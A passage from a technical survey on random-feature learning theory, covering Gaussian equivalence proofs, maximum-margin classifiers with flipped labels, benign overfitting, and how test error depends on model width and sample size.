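The formula depends on the weight vectors only through the eigenvalues of the matrix they form, so it also covers weights that are not independent. Gerace and colleagues compared Gaussian weight vectors with orthogonal ones at n/d = 2, for ridge regression on linear labels and for logistic regression on sign labels. Orthogonal weights always gave the lower error, made the data separable at a smaller width, and approached the infinite-width error with fewer features. Simulations at d = 256 with the Hadamard and discrete cosine transform matrices, which are orthogonal but deterministic, matched the prediction for random orthogonal weights.

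Orthogonal weights have an advantage over Gaussian weights because they cover the input space more evenly. Let W be the matrix with one row wⱼ/√d per feature. With unlimited data, the features can recover a share ζ²e/(1 + ζ²e) of the part of u along an eigenvector of WᵀW with eigenvalue e. This share grows more slowly as e increases. Gaussian weights cover some directions several times over and others hardly at all, while orthogonal weights give every direction the same eigenvalue once N ≥ d. For σ = sign and N = d, orthogonal features can express 64% of the variance of the true score and Gaussian features 48%. These shares rise to 78% and 70% at N = 2d, and to 95% and 94% at N = 10d. The advantage is largest for narrow models and disappears in the kernel limit.

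### Results for the hidden manifold

To study the second reading, Gerace and colleagues fixed the ratio of latent to observed dimensions at d/N = 0.1 and increased the number of samples n, using σ = erf and the square loss. With a very small penalty λ, the error peaked at n = N. Larger penalties lowered the peak, and with the best penalty the error fell towards 0.0325 as n/N grew.

That remaining error is a property of the data. With ten observed coordinates per latent dimension, linear estimates capture about 99% of the variance of the true score. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.9948 and an error of arccos(0.9948)/π ≈ 0.0325. More samples do not reduce this error, because a classifier that is linear in the observed coordinates cannot use the information in the nonlinear remainder. Gerace and colleagues suggest trying networks with hidden layers on this problem.

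They also mapped the error, with the best penalty, against n/N and d/N. When d is much larger than N, the observed coordinates look like independent noise and the labels look random, so tuning does not help. When d/N is small, the error is low even with fewer samples than observed coordinates, as long as n is at least roughly d. The number of samples per latent dimension therefore matters more than the number per parameter.

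### How the prediction became a theorem

A proof must solve the model with Gaussian features exactly, then show that the actual random features give the same limits. Dhifallah and Lu (2020) did the first by proving the replica formula for Gaussian features, convex losses and a ridge penalty.

An important ingredient in the second part is a central limit theorem from *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020). It gives conditions under which u and s are jointly Gaussian when the coefficients are fixed in advance. The weight vectors can come from a trained network, and some of them can be strongly correlated, as long as the sum of the fourth powers of their inner products is much smaller than √N.

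The theorem's requirement on the coefficients depends on the activation. Activations such as the ReLU have a quadratic component, meaning E[σ(G)(G² − 1)] ≠ 0. The quadratic parts of all the features grow with the length of x, which gives the features a shared source of variation. The theorem then requires the coefficients to nearly cancel when summed. Odd activations, with σ(−u) = −σ(u), have no quadratic component, so this cancellation isn't needed when the weights are random.

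Training on real features and training on Gaussian features produce different coefficient vectors, and a central limit theorem for one fixed vector does not show that the two have the same M and Q. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence still holds after training, even when a deep generative network produces the inputs. They tested a generalised version of Gerace and colleagues' formula, which uses only means and covariances, on inputs from an image generator trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The formula matched the simulated test errors for several losses.

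Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for random weights. They used Lindeberg's method, which replaces the samples one at a time:

1. Start with real features for all n training samples. Give the first sample Gaussian features instead, then the second, and so on, keeping every label the same. After n replacements the data are those of the Gaussian model.
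2. To compare the minimum of the training objective before and after replacement k, compare both with the minimum when sample k is left out altogether.
3. Approximate the objective without sample k by a quadratic function around its minimum. Adding the sample then raises the minimum by the smallest value of (z − ω)²/(2V) + ℓ(y, z), the same one-dimensional problem as in the saddle-point equations.
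4. V is nearly the same for both kinds of features. The score ω comes from coefficients that are independent of sample k, so the central limit theorem applies, and ω and u have nearly the same joint distribution in both cases.
5. Each replacement therefore changes the expected value of any smooth function of the minimum, divided by N, by at most about N^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. There are n replacements, and n is proportional to N, so the total change is about N^(−1/2) and vanishes in the limit.

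The sample must be left out of training because fitting pulls its score towards its label, so the score is no longer Gaussian. Hu and Lu show this in simulations of logistic regression with d = 600, N = 900 and n = 1,800, where the score's distribution becomes less Gaussian as λ decreases. The central limit theorem also fails if a few coefficients dominate the sum, and much of their proof is devoted to showing that even the largest coefficient stays small.

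This argument covers the training loss. To extend it to the test error, Hu and Lu add a small multiple of Q or M to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to that multiple equals the value of Q or M at the fitted coefficients. Since the replacement argument also works for the modified objectives, both models have the same overlaps and therefore the same test error.

Montanari and Saeed (2022) proved a more general version that is not tied to one feature map. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, describe its central assumption as requiring the fitted coefficients to lie in a set of directions along which projections of the features are uniformly close to Gaussian. They regard this as a significant limitation because it assumes the central limit theorem for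 the fitted score.

| Work | What it establishes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Goldt and colleagues | u and s are jointly Gaussian for fixed coefficients | Gaussian latent inputs; weight vectors of equal length with limited correlations; smooth activation (Lipschitz is enough, with a slower rate); bounded coefficients that avoid certain directions |
| Dhifallah and Lu | The replica formula is exact for Gaussian features | Gaussian features; convex loss; ridge penalty |
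| Hu and Lu | Real and Gaussian features give the same training loss and test error | Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian weights; labels that depend on one direction; odd activation with three bounded derivatives; convex loss with three derivatives; strongly convex, smooth penalty |
| Montanari and Saeed | The same equivalence for more general features | Projections uniformly close to Gaussian over a set of directions that contains the fitted one |

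For the test error, Hu and Lu also assume that the limit of the modified training objective in the Gaussian model exists and is differentiable, and that the variance Q does not vanish.

These conditions exclude several of the cases above. The logistic loss satisfies them, but the hinge loss does not because it has a corner. The ReLU is not odd, and the sign function, which Gerace and colleagues used for most of their plots, is discontinuous. Requiring λ > 0 excludes the exact ridgeless limit. Hu and Lu expect the equivalence to hold for more general activations, and their simulations with ReLU features, the square loss, d = 200 and n = 600 agree with the Gaussian prediction. One error bound in their proof for the test error shrinks only like N^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms, so the theorem does not explain why the agreement is so close at d = 200.

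The result also assumes the proportional limit. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats Gaussian equivalence for random features as settled when n, d and N grow in proportion, but shows that it can fail when n and N grow like d².

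## Maximum-margin classification with noisy labels

The logistic results so far include a ridge penalty. Without one, the logistic loss has no minimum on separable data, because scaling up any θ that separates the data lowers the loss. Infinitely many directions separate the data, so the choice among them depends on the training algorithm.

Under gradient descent, the direction of the coefficient vector θ tends to the maximum-margin separator, the unit vector u that maximises the smallest value of yᵢu·xᵢ. Let sᵢ = yᵢθ·xᵢ. When sᵢ is large, sample i has a loss of about e^(−sᵢ), and each gradient step adds yᵢxᵢ to θ with a weight proportional to e^(−sᵢ). If two samples have s = 10 and s = 12, the first gets about 7 times the weight of the second. Once θ has doubled in length, the values are 20 and 24 and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the samples with the smallest sᵢ still move θ, so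 θ points along a positive combination of their vectors yᵢxᵢ, and this property characterises the maximum-margin separator. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges for every separable data set if the step size is small enough. Convergence is slow because the length of θ grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps.

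The maximum-margin separator can also be defined as the θ of smallest norm with yᵢθ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every sample. Samples for which equality holds are called support vectors. The minimum-norm fit to labels of ±1 solves the same problem, but with equality required for every sample. The maximum-margin separator is therefore the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm fit, and it too fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

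### An exact theory for Gaussian features

In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found the limiting margin and test error when d and n grow in proportion. They assume that the features are Gaussian, that the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix stay between two positive constants, and that the label is +1 with probability f(θ\*·x).

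With isotropic features the answer fits in a few lines. Let G be the true score θ\*·x, scaled to variance one, let T = yG, and let Z be an independent standard normal variable. For a unit vector θ whose score has correlation c with G, the quantity yθ·x behaves like cT + √(1 − c²)Z. A margin of κ is achievable if some c between 0 and 1 satisfies

E[max(0, κ − cT − √(1 − c²)Z)²] ≤ (1 − c²) d/n.

The largest such κ is the limiting margin. The test error is the probability that cT + √(1 − c²)Z is negative, where c is the value that achieves this margin.

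The left side measures how far the samples fall short of the margin κ when the rest of θ is chosen without using the data. The right side measures how much of this shortfall a good choice can remove, which increases with the number of free dimensions per sample. The proof makes this precise with Gordon's comparison inequality. Finding the margin is a min-max problem that contains the n × d feature matrix, and the inequality bounds its value by that of a simpler problem with one random vector of length n and one of length d. Because the original problem is convex, the bound holds in both directions. For a general covariance, the simpler problem reduces to three nonlinear equations. The hardest step was to show that these equations have only one solution, which Montanari and colleagues did by constructing an infinite-dimensional convex problem with the same solutions.

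Setting κ = 0 extends the separability criterion from the previous section to any covariance in this class. The covariance affects the threshold only through the variance of the true score. Minimising over c and integrating by parts over Z also shows that, just above the threshold, the test error on noisy labels equals the threshold value of d/n. This is why the threshold width and the error just above it were both 0.37 in the logistic example with n/d = 3.

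The table below gives the formula's values when each label is the sign of the true score, flipped with probability 10%. The theorem requires a continuous f, but a steep continuous curve gives practically the same numbers. Errors are measured against the correct labels, before any flipping. The last column is for least squares on the ±1 labels, using the minimum-norm solution when d exceeds n.

| d/n | Error, maximum margin | Error, least squares |
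|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (threshold) | 29% | 22% |
| 1 | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 38% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% |

The maximum-margin error rises from the threshold onwards, so there is no second descent. In regression, the error has to fall just past the threshold because it is infinite there, but classification error is bounded, so it doesn't have to fall. As in isotropic regression, every increase in d also makes the target harder to learn.

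The margin also increases with d/n, so in this setting a larger margin goes with a larger error. Montanari and colleagues compared the exact error with a classical bound proportional to √(d/n)/κ. Even without its constant factor of 4, the bound exceeded 1 throughout, so it does not constrain the error probability.

When extra features add new information, the error curve has a different shape. In one example, the label depends equally on 800 features, and the classifier is trained on 400 samples using the first d features. Past the threshold, the error falls until d reaches 800 and then rises.

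### Random features and their wide limit

Montanari and colleagues applied their theorem to the Gaussian substitute for random features from the previous section and obtained the substitute's exact error. In 2020 they could only conjecture that the real nonlinear features have the same limiting margin and error.

Simulations to test the conjecture, with ReLU features, n/d = 2, and d = 200 and 400, agreed closely with the formula, and the error fell steadily as N grew past the threshold. Repeating the experiment with a different activation that has the same constants μ₁ and μ\* gave almost identical results. The steady decline with width was observed in these plots, but it is not a theorem for every choice of parameters.

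They did prove what happens to the Gaussian model in the wide limit. It predicts like a linear classifier on the d original inputs that maximises a "soft" margin, meaning that it may misclassify some training samples at a cost. Rewriting their soft-margin problem shows that this classifier minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢv·xᵢ)² + ((d/n)/ζ²)‖v‖²,

where ζ = μ₁/μ\* as before. The penalty (d/n)/ζ² is the same self-induced penalty as in random-feature regression. As in regression, the wide model uses the nonlinear remainder to fit wrong labels with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

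If n/d is also large, the penalty becomes negligible and v approaches the direction of the true coefficients. If f is increasing and f(0) = 1/2, the excess error then tends to zero, even though the model fits every noisy label. For any fixed n/d, the excess error stays positive.

### From the Gaussian model to real features

*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proves the conjecture for nonlinear activations σ with bounded first and second derivatives, provided that σ(G) and σ″(G) both have mean zero. Smooth odd functions such as erf satisfy these conditions, but the ReLU does not, so the simulations are still the only evidence that the conjecture holds for the ReLU.

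Earlier universality proofs did not cover this case because they concern training objectives that are averages over the samples. The margin is a minimum, and changing a single sample could in principle change it a lot. The proof rules this out by looking at the problem from the side of the samples:

1. The maximum margin equals the smallest possible length of Σᵢ uᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the weights uᵢ are nonnegative and add up to one. Only support vectors can have positive weight.
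2. Equal weights already give a length below some constant, so the best weights do too.
3. With high probability, the length is at least a constant times √n‖u‖, minus another constant. The best weights therefore satisfy ‖u‖ ≤ C/√n for some constant C.
4. Weights that add up to one can be this small only if at least a fixed fraction of them are positive.

The number of support vectors is thus proportional to n. The margin is a weighted average over many samples, so methods for averages apply, but they require a further proof that no single coefficient dominates the fitted score.

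The same paper extends bounds on the excess error from Gaussian features to independent sub-Gaussian ones. The upper bound resembles that of Tsigler and Bartlett for ridge regression and is small under similar conditions. The lower bound is a constant times n/d, so a maximum-margin classifier in this model can approach the best possible error only if it is heavily overparameterised.

### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

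In the table for isotropic features, the maximum-margin and least-squares errors become nearly equal as d/n grows. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that the two classifiers eventually become identical. With enough weak directions, XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, as in linear regression. The minimum-norm fit to the labels then gives every yᵢxᵢ a positive weight, so it is also the maximum-margin solution, and every sample is a support vector. For isotropic Gaussian features, the classifiers coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n once d > 10n ln n + n − 1, or about 70,000 features for 1,000 samples. In experiments, they coincided well before the paper's theorems for unequal variances guarantee it.

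Muthukumar and colleagues then compared regression and classification on the same features. Suppose the true score has variance one and depends on a single strong direction. The fitted score at a new input equals S times the true score plus an independent error with standard deviation C. They call S the survival of the signal and C the contamination. The errors are

regression: (1 − S)² + C²

classification: arctan(C/S)/π.

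Regression needs S close to one and C close to zero. Classification only needs C to be small compared with S, because multiplying the score by a positive number does not change its sign.

The example has 1,000 samples, one strong direction that contains the signal, and ten million weak directions, each with variance 0.1. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of 1,000, which is their total variance divided by the number of samples. They shrink the signal to μ/(μ + 1,000) of its size, where μ is the variance of the strong direction. The regression column shows the error of a fit to the noiseless true scores, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. The classification column is for a fit to ±1 labels, 10% of them flipped, and counts errors against the correct labels.

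| Variance of the strong direction | S in regression | Regression error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 48% |

In the middle row, the regression fit loses 91% of the signal and is barely better than predicting zero, yet the classifier is right 95% of the time. The contamination is spread over so many directions that even the shrunken signal is large by comparison. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies S by 0.8 in the classification fit, which makes the classifier somewhat less accurate but leaves most predicted signs correct. In the lower two rows every sample is a support vector, so the same figures hold for the maximum-margin classifier.

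Regression fails here mostly because its predictions are too small. Multiplying the middle row's regression predictions by 11 would reduce the error from 0.83 to about 0.01, although the rescaled model would no longer fit the training labels.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the gap between classification and regression persists in the limit. One case of their theorem has n^(3/2) features, with √n strong directions that together account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. The regression error tends to zero if q < 1/2 and to the error of always predicting zero if q > 1/2. The classification error tends to zero if q < 3/4 and to 50% if q > 3/4. When q is between 1/2 and 3/4, overfitting flipped labels is therefore benign for classification, while regression fails even on noiseless data.

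### Flipped labels and the strength of the signal

Another line of work bounds the error at finite n in a model with two clusters. An input from class y = ±1 is x = ym + z, where m is a fixed vector and z is random noise with mean zero. Each label is then flipped with probability η < 1/2. The length of m measures the strength of the signal. No classifier can have a test error below η on noisy labels, so overfitting is benign if the test error of the maximum-margin classifier tends to η.

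Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved such a result for sub-Gaussian noise with a nearly isotropic covariance. Their result covers only weak signals, with ‖m‖² much smaller than d/n. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, allowed more general covariances and stronger signals but assumed that no labels are flipped.

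Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, covered strong signals with flipped labels and replaced the sub-Gaussian assumption with mild moment conditions. The noise vectors may also differ widely in length, as long as they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to m. With isotropic noise and d large enough, their bound on the test error is, up to constants that depend on the noise distribution,

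η + (1 − 2η)^(−2) [ηn/d + 1/‖m‖² + d/(n‖m‖⁴)].

The last term shows that ‖m‖ must be much larger than (d/n)^(1/4). For Gaussian noise and d much larger than n², Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It is easy to meet if every feature carries a little information. For example, with n = 1,000 and d = 100 million, the class means must differ from zero by much more than 0.002 standard deviations in each coordinate. But if ‖m‖ stays fixed, adding features that carry no signal eventually makes the classifier fail.

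The theorem requires the dimension d to be of order n² for sub-Gaussian noise, and of order n³ if the coordinates have only four finite moments. These results therefore apply to much more extreme overparameterisation than in the proportional limit.

The term ηn/d does not contain m, so a stronger signal cannot reduce it. To see where it comes from, suppose that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and to m, with squared length d. Let w be the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that every training sample has yw·x ≥ 1 for its observed label, and let b = w·m. In a correctly labelled sample the signal contributes b, and the noise has to supply the remaining 1 − b. In a flipped sample the signal contributes −b, so the noise has to supply 1 + b. Minimising the norm of w gives

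b = (1 − 2η)/(1 + d/(n‖m‖²)).

Without flipped labels, b tends to one as the signal grows, and w needs no noise component. When some labels are flipped, b never exceeds 1 − 2η. The noise component keeps a squared length of about 4η(1 − η)n/d however strong the signal is, because a stronger signal also makes the flipped samples harder to fit.

The score of a new sample, multiplied by its correct label, has mean b and standard deviation ‖w‖ if the noise is isotropic. The table shows how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero when d/n = 100.

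| ‖m‖² | No flipped labels | 10% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 30.2 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 13.1 |

With flipped labels, the separation levels off at about 13.3. The angle between the separator w and the signal m also widens, with its cosine falling from 0.49 at ‖m‖² = 100 to 0.13 at ‖m‖² = 10,000. The error still does not increase, because ‖m‖ grows by a larger factor than the cosine shrinks.

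How much this limit matters depends on the noise distribution. Gaussian noise practically never reaches 13 standard deviations, so the remaining excess error is negligible. With heavy-tailed noise the excess error can be larger, but if the noise is symmetric, Chebyshev's inequality still bounds the error on correct labels at about 0.3% in this example.

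## How many features are enough: samples and widths that grow faster than the dimension

In the proportional limit, a random-feature model can learn at most the linear part of its target, because there are too few samples to estimate a quadratic part. There are also too few features, since N features span only an N-dimensional space of functions. To learn more, the model needs both the sample size n and the width N to grow faster than the dimension d.

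### The staircase

Any finite-variance function on the sphere is the sum of a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The degree-k part is a polynomial of degree k that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Let C_k be the number of coefficients needed to specify the degree-k part. When d is large, C_k is close to dᵏ/k!.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved that the smaller of n and N determines which parts of the target function the model learns. If this smaller number lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the fitted function approaches the target's best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ, and the excess error tends to the variance of the part of the target above degree ℓ. The theorem requires n and N to differ from each other, and from every whole power of d, by a factor of at least d^δ for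 some δ > 0. Ghorbani and colleagues had already proved the two extreme cases, infinite N and infinite n.

The table below gives the counts for d = 100. The target in the last two columns has total variance 1, split among the first four degrees.

| Degree | Coefficients | Variance of the target at this degree | Excess error once the model has learned this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
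| 2 | 5,049 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.1 | 0 |

With 1,000 samples, the model learns the linear part and little else, however many features it has. With 30,000 samples and many more than 30,000 features, it also learns most of the quadratic part. Learning the cubic part requires well over 171,600 samples and well over 171,600 features. A model with 1,000 features learns only the linear part, even from a million samples.

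The steps come from the eigenvalues of the kernel. The activation function also splits into parts of different degrees, and its degree-k part is spread evenly over all the degree-k functions, so each of them has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/C_k. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the degrees up to ℓ act like the strong directions in linear regression, and the higher degrees act like the weak tail. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show in their proof sketch that the tail again acts as a self-induced penalty, which is too small to shrink the strong directions noticeably. Because there are far more samples than strong directions, the label noise and the unlearned part of the target average out.

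The activation must have a nonzero part at every degree the model is supposed to learn, and some variance at much higher degrees to supply the penalty. The ReLU fails this condition when the model is supposed to learn degree 3 or higher. Since max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2, a sum of ReLU features without offsets is a linear function plus an even one, so it has no cubic part at any width. A shifted ReLU, max(0, u − c) with c ≠ 0, generally satisfies the condition.

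Mei and colleagues tested the theorem with a shifted ReLU, d = 50, no label noise and a target with the variances in the table. They computed the error of the minimum-norm fit over a grid of n and N. The plot looked symmetric in n and N, with a high peak along the line N = n. Even with n and N near d³ = 125,000, the error stayed above zero, as expected, because the degree-4 part has 291,550 coefficients.

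The theorem also covers λ = 0 exactly. Mei and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the minimum-norm fit with N much larger than n does at least as well as any other method based on the same kernel, up to a vanishing difference. If the target is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, the excess error tends to zero even though the model interpolates noisy labels. This is benign overfitting in the strict sense, and it depends on the dimension growing along with the sample.

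### Flat or still falling?

According to the theorem, widening the model with n fixed lowers the error in steps, one each time N passes a power of d. Once N exceeds n by a factor d^δ, the error equals that of the infinitely wide model, up to a vanishing difference, and adding more features has a negligible effect. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest a width of about n^(1+δ) for some small δ. In the proportional limit, however, the ridgeless error kept falling as N increased beyond n.

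The two results describe the same curve at different scales. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, computed the error when n and N are both of order d^κ with N/n fixed, for every positive κ. Their formula is especially simple when κ is not a whole number. Let F be the variance of the target above the degree that the model learns. As λ goes to zero, the excess error becomes

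F + (F + τ²) N/(n − N) if N < n,

F + (F + τ²) n/(N − n) if N > n.

The second term in the lower line is F + τ² at N = 2n, one ninth of that at N = 10n, and one ninety-ninth at N = 100n. The term vanishes if N/n grows like a power of d, so the curve looks flat, but if N/n stays fixed as d grows, the term remains and the curve visibly declines at larger values of N/n.

A model with far fewer features than samples performs as well as a very wide one if it has enough features to fit polynomials of the same degree. In this case, the second descent only reverses the rise in test error near the interpolation threshold. Adding features gives a lasting improvement only if they allow the model to fit polynomials of a higher degree and the sample size n is large enough to learn them.

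### Between the steps

At n of order d^ℓ the model is partway through learning the degree-ℓ part. Hu and colleagues found that, if N is of the same order, the theorem of Mei and Montanari describes this transition after a change of variables:

- C_ℓ replaces the dimension d.
- The degree-ℓ part of the target replaces the linear part.
- The higher-degree parts of the target act as noise, and the model learns the lower-degree parts exactly.
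- ζ² becomes the activation's variance at degree ℓ divided by its variance above degree ℓ.

The peak at N = n and the critical signal-to-noise ratio therefore recur at every step. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 12,500, the errors matched the formula closely, and the lowest error came at very large N/n. The theorem assumes λ > 0 and a target whose coefficients from degree ℓ upwards are random. Hu and colleagues conjecture that it holds for every fixed target. Mei and colleagues proved this away from the transitions.

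More peaks can appear as the sample grows. When n = C_ℓ, the model has exactly one sample per degree-ℓ coefficient. All degree-ℓ functions have the same eigenvalue, so this case resembles isotropic linear regression at its threshold. The self-induced penalty keeps the peak finite and may remove it. The table shows the degree-ℓ contribution to the excess error for a very wide model with λ = 0. The degree-ℓ signal has variance 1, and so does the noise, which combines the label noise and the higher-degree parts.

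| n/C_ℓ | ζ² = 20 | ζ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With ζ² = 20, the activation has little variance at high degrees, so the penalty is too weak for this much noise and the error nearly doubles before it falls. The same thing can happen at each step, so the curve can have several descents. For d = 100, as the sample size n grows, the peaks would be near n = 100, 5,049 and 171,600. When N varies at fixed n, the only peak is at N = n.

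This example also shows that larger width is not always best. At n = C_ℓ and ζ² = 20, a model with N well below d^ℓ but well above d^(ℓ−1) cannot represent the degree-ℓ part and leaves it at zero. That part then contributes 1 to the error, compared with 1.89 for the infinitely wide model. Hu and colleagues call such cases under-regularised. They find that with the best λ at each point, the peaks disappear and the error falls steadily as either N or n grows.

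### A formula without the dimension

For a real data set, n, N and d are fixed, so there is no way to tell which power of d the sample size should follow. A formula that uses the kernel's actual eigenvalues does not require choosing a power. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, derived one by assuming that the kernel's eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved it under a weaker condition.

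Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel and vᵢ² the variance of the target along the i-th eigenfunction. Divide the features by √N and add λ‖a‖² to the sum of squared training errors. The first step is to find the effective penalty κ from

(n − s)(N − s) = λN/κ, where s = Σᵢ Lᵢ and Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ).

Lᵢ is the share of the target along direction i that the model learns, and s is the effective number of directions learned. It cannot exceed n or N, and at λ = 0 it equals the smaller of the two. With D = Σᵢ Lᵢ², the test error including label noise is

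[τ² + Σᵢ vᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)(1 − Lᵢ(N − s)/(N − D))] / [1 − (D(N − 2s) + s²)/(n(N − D))].

The error depends on n, N, λ, the noise, the eigenvalues and the target's variance along each eigenfunction. The input dimension and the activation affect the error only through these quantities.

For N > n and λ → 0 the formula reduces to the error of the infinitely wide model plus

[τ² + Σᵢ vᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)] n/(N − n).

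This extends the ridgeless formula of Mei and Montanari to any spectrum. The following table applies it to the earlier target with d = 100 and no label noise. The activation's variance is split equally between degree 1, degree 2, degree 3 and all higher degrees combined.

| N/n | Excess error, n = 1,000 | Excess error, n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
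| 100 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| ∞ | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Staircase prediction | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At d = 100 the steps are not sharp. With 30,000 samples the wide model learns only 73% of the quadratic part on average, and already 7% of the cubic part. But the advice about width still holds. Ten features per sample bring the error within about 14% of the infinite-width value, and a hundred bring it within about 1%.

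Defilippis and colleagues prove that, for typical spectra and suitable λ > 0, the relative error of the formula is of order 1/√n + 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the guarantee is relative, it remains useful when the test error goes to zero. Their main condition concerns the eigenfunctions, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every quadratic form in these scaled eigenfunctions must stay close to its mean, with exponentially small probabilities of large deviations, both for a random input and for a random weight vector. Independent sub-Gaussian coordinates satisfy this condition, but many nonlinear feature maps do not. The theorem does not yet cover uniform data on the sphere, although the formula reproduces the known limits there. The guarantee weakens as λ shrinks, so the theorem does not cover the exact minimum-norm fit.

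The formula was also accurate in experiments well outside these conditions. For 300 images from Fashion-MNIST and features built from the error function (erf), it closely matched the simulated error across a range of widths and penalties.

### The smallest sufficient width

How many features does a model need if λ is tuned as well? Defilippis and colleagues answer this for power laws, with μᵢ = i^(−α) and vᵢ² = i^(−β), where α and β are both greater than 1. A larger β means that the target is more concentrated on the leading eigenfunctions. With noisy labels and β at most 2α + 1, the fastest possible decay of the excess error is

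n^(−(β−1)/β),

which matches the known optimal rate for ridge regression. The smallest width that attains it is of order

n^(1/β) if β ≤ α + 1,

n^(1−α/β) if α + 1 ≤ β ≤ 2α + 1.

For β above 2α + 1, neither the rate nor the required width improves any further.

When α = 2 and β = 3, the excess error falls like n^(−2/3), and a width of order n^(1/3) is enough. For a million samples, that is about 100 features, ignoring constants. Rudi and Rosasco's earlier upper bound, from 2017, gave n^(2/3), or about 10,000 features. A simpler form of their result became known as the rule that roughly √n features are enough.

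These widths are far below n, whereas the staircase theorem suggested a width somewhat above n. The penalty is the main reason for the difference. With the best λ and noisy labels, the model learns only about n^(1/β) directions and leaves most of the noise unfitted, so a small set of features can be enough. A ridgeless model with N > n fits n directions, and its error contains the term n/(N − n), so it needs many features per sample. Mei and colleagues also point out that the √n rule concerns the worst target in a class, with the dimension fixed and constants ignored, while their theorem gives the limiting error for each target as d grows.

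In the power-law setting, a small model can also reach the optimal rate without a ridge penalty, because its limited width regularises it instead. If β is less than α + 1, a width of order n^(1/β) achieves this rate for any λ below the usual best value. With α = β = 2 and a million samples, that is about 1,000 features. But if N is at least n and λ is close to zero, noisy labels keep the excess error above a positive constant however large the sample. With this kind of spectrum and a vanishing penalty, the best width is far below the interpolation threshold.

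### More features at the best ridge

The counterexamples to large width all use too small a penalty. Simon and colleagues prove from their formula that if λ is set to its best nonnegative value for each n and N, more features and more samples always lower the test error. This holds for every spectrum and target, so an infinitely wide model is the best of its family. The result depends on the Gaussian assumption behind the formula.

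A wider model can match any κ available to a narrower one and have a lower test error. Fixing κ also fixes every Lᵢ, s and D, and for any N above s, some nonnegative λ produces that κ. Because D is never larger than s, the ratio (N − s)/(N − D) increases with N, which lowers the numerator of the test error. The fraction subtracted in the denominator also falls, because its derivative with respect to N is proportional to −(s − D)². Extra samples help in the same way, since n appears only in the denominator once κ is fixed.

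The formula also gives the training error, which is (1 − s/n)² times the test error, so the training error is much smaller than the test error only if the model learns nearly n directions. Simon and colleagues show that, for a class of power-law problems, an infinitely wide model gets close to the lowest possible test error only if its training error is far below its test error. They call this obligatory overfitting, in contrast to benign overfitting, where interpolation is harmless but not necessary.

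The condition on the exponents is easiest to see without label noise. For large n and β below 2α + 1, the test error of the infinitely wide model is then proportional to

s^(−(β−1)) / (1 − (1 − 1/α)s/n).

Increasing s reduces the bias but also shrinks the denominator. The test error keeps falling until s = n if and only if β ≥ α, that is, when the target's variances decay at least as fast as the eigenvalues. With α = 2 and β = 3, a model with s = n/2 has a training error one quarter of its test error, and its test error is 2.7 times that of the interpolating model.

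Simon and colleagues used convolutional kernels on standard image data sets and measured exponents that meet their criteria. The lowest test error did occur at a training error close to zero.

Label noise narrows the range of such cases. Repeating the calculation with noise shows that zero is the best nonnegative penalty only if

τ² ≤ (β − α)/(α − 1) · Σᵢ vᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)²,

where the Lᵢ are those of the interpolating model. The sum on the right shrinks as n grows. If the noise level stays fixed, the inequality must eventually fail, and from then on a positive penalty gives a lower error than interpolation.

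## Fixed input dimension: when interpolation does harm

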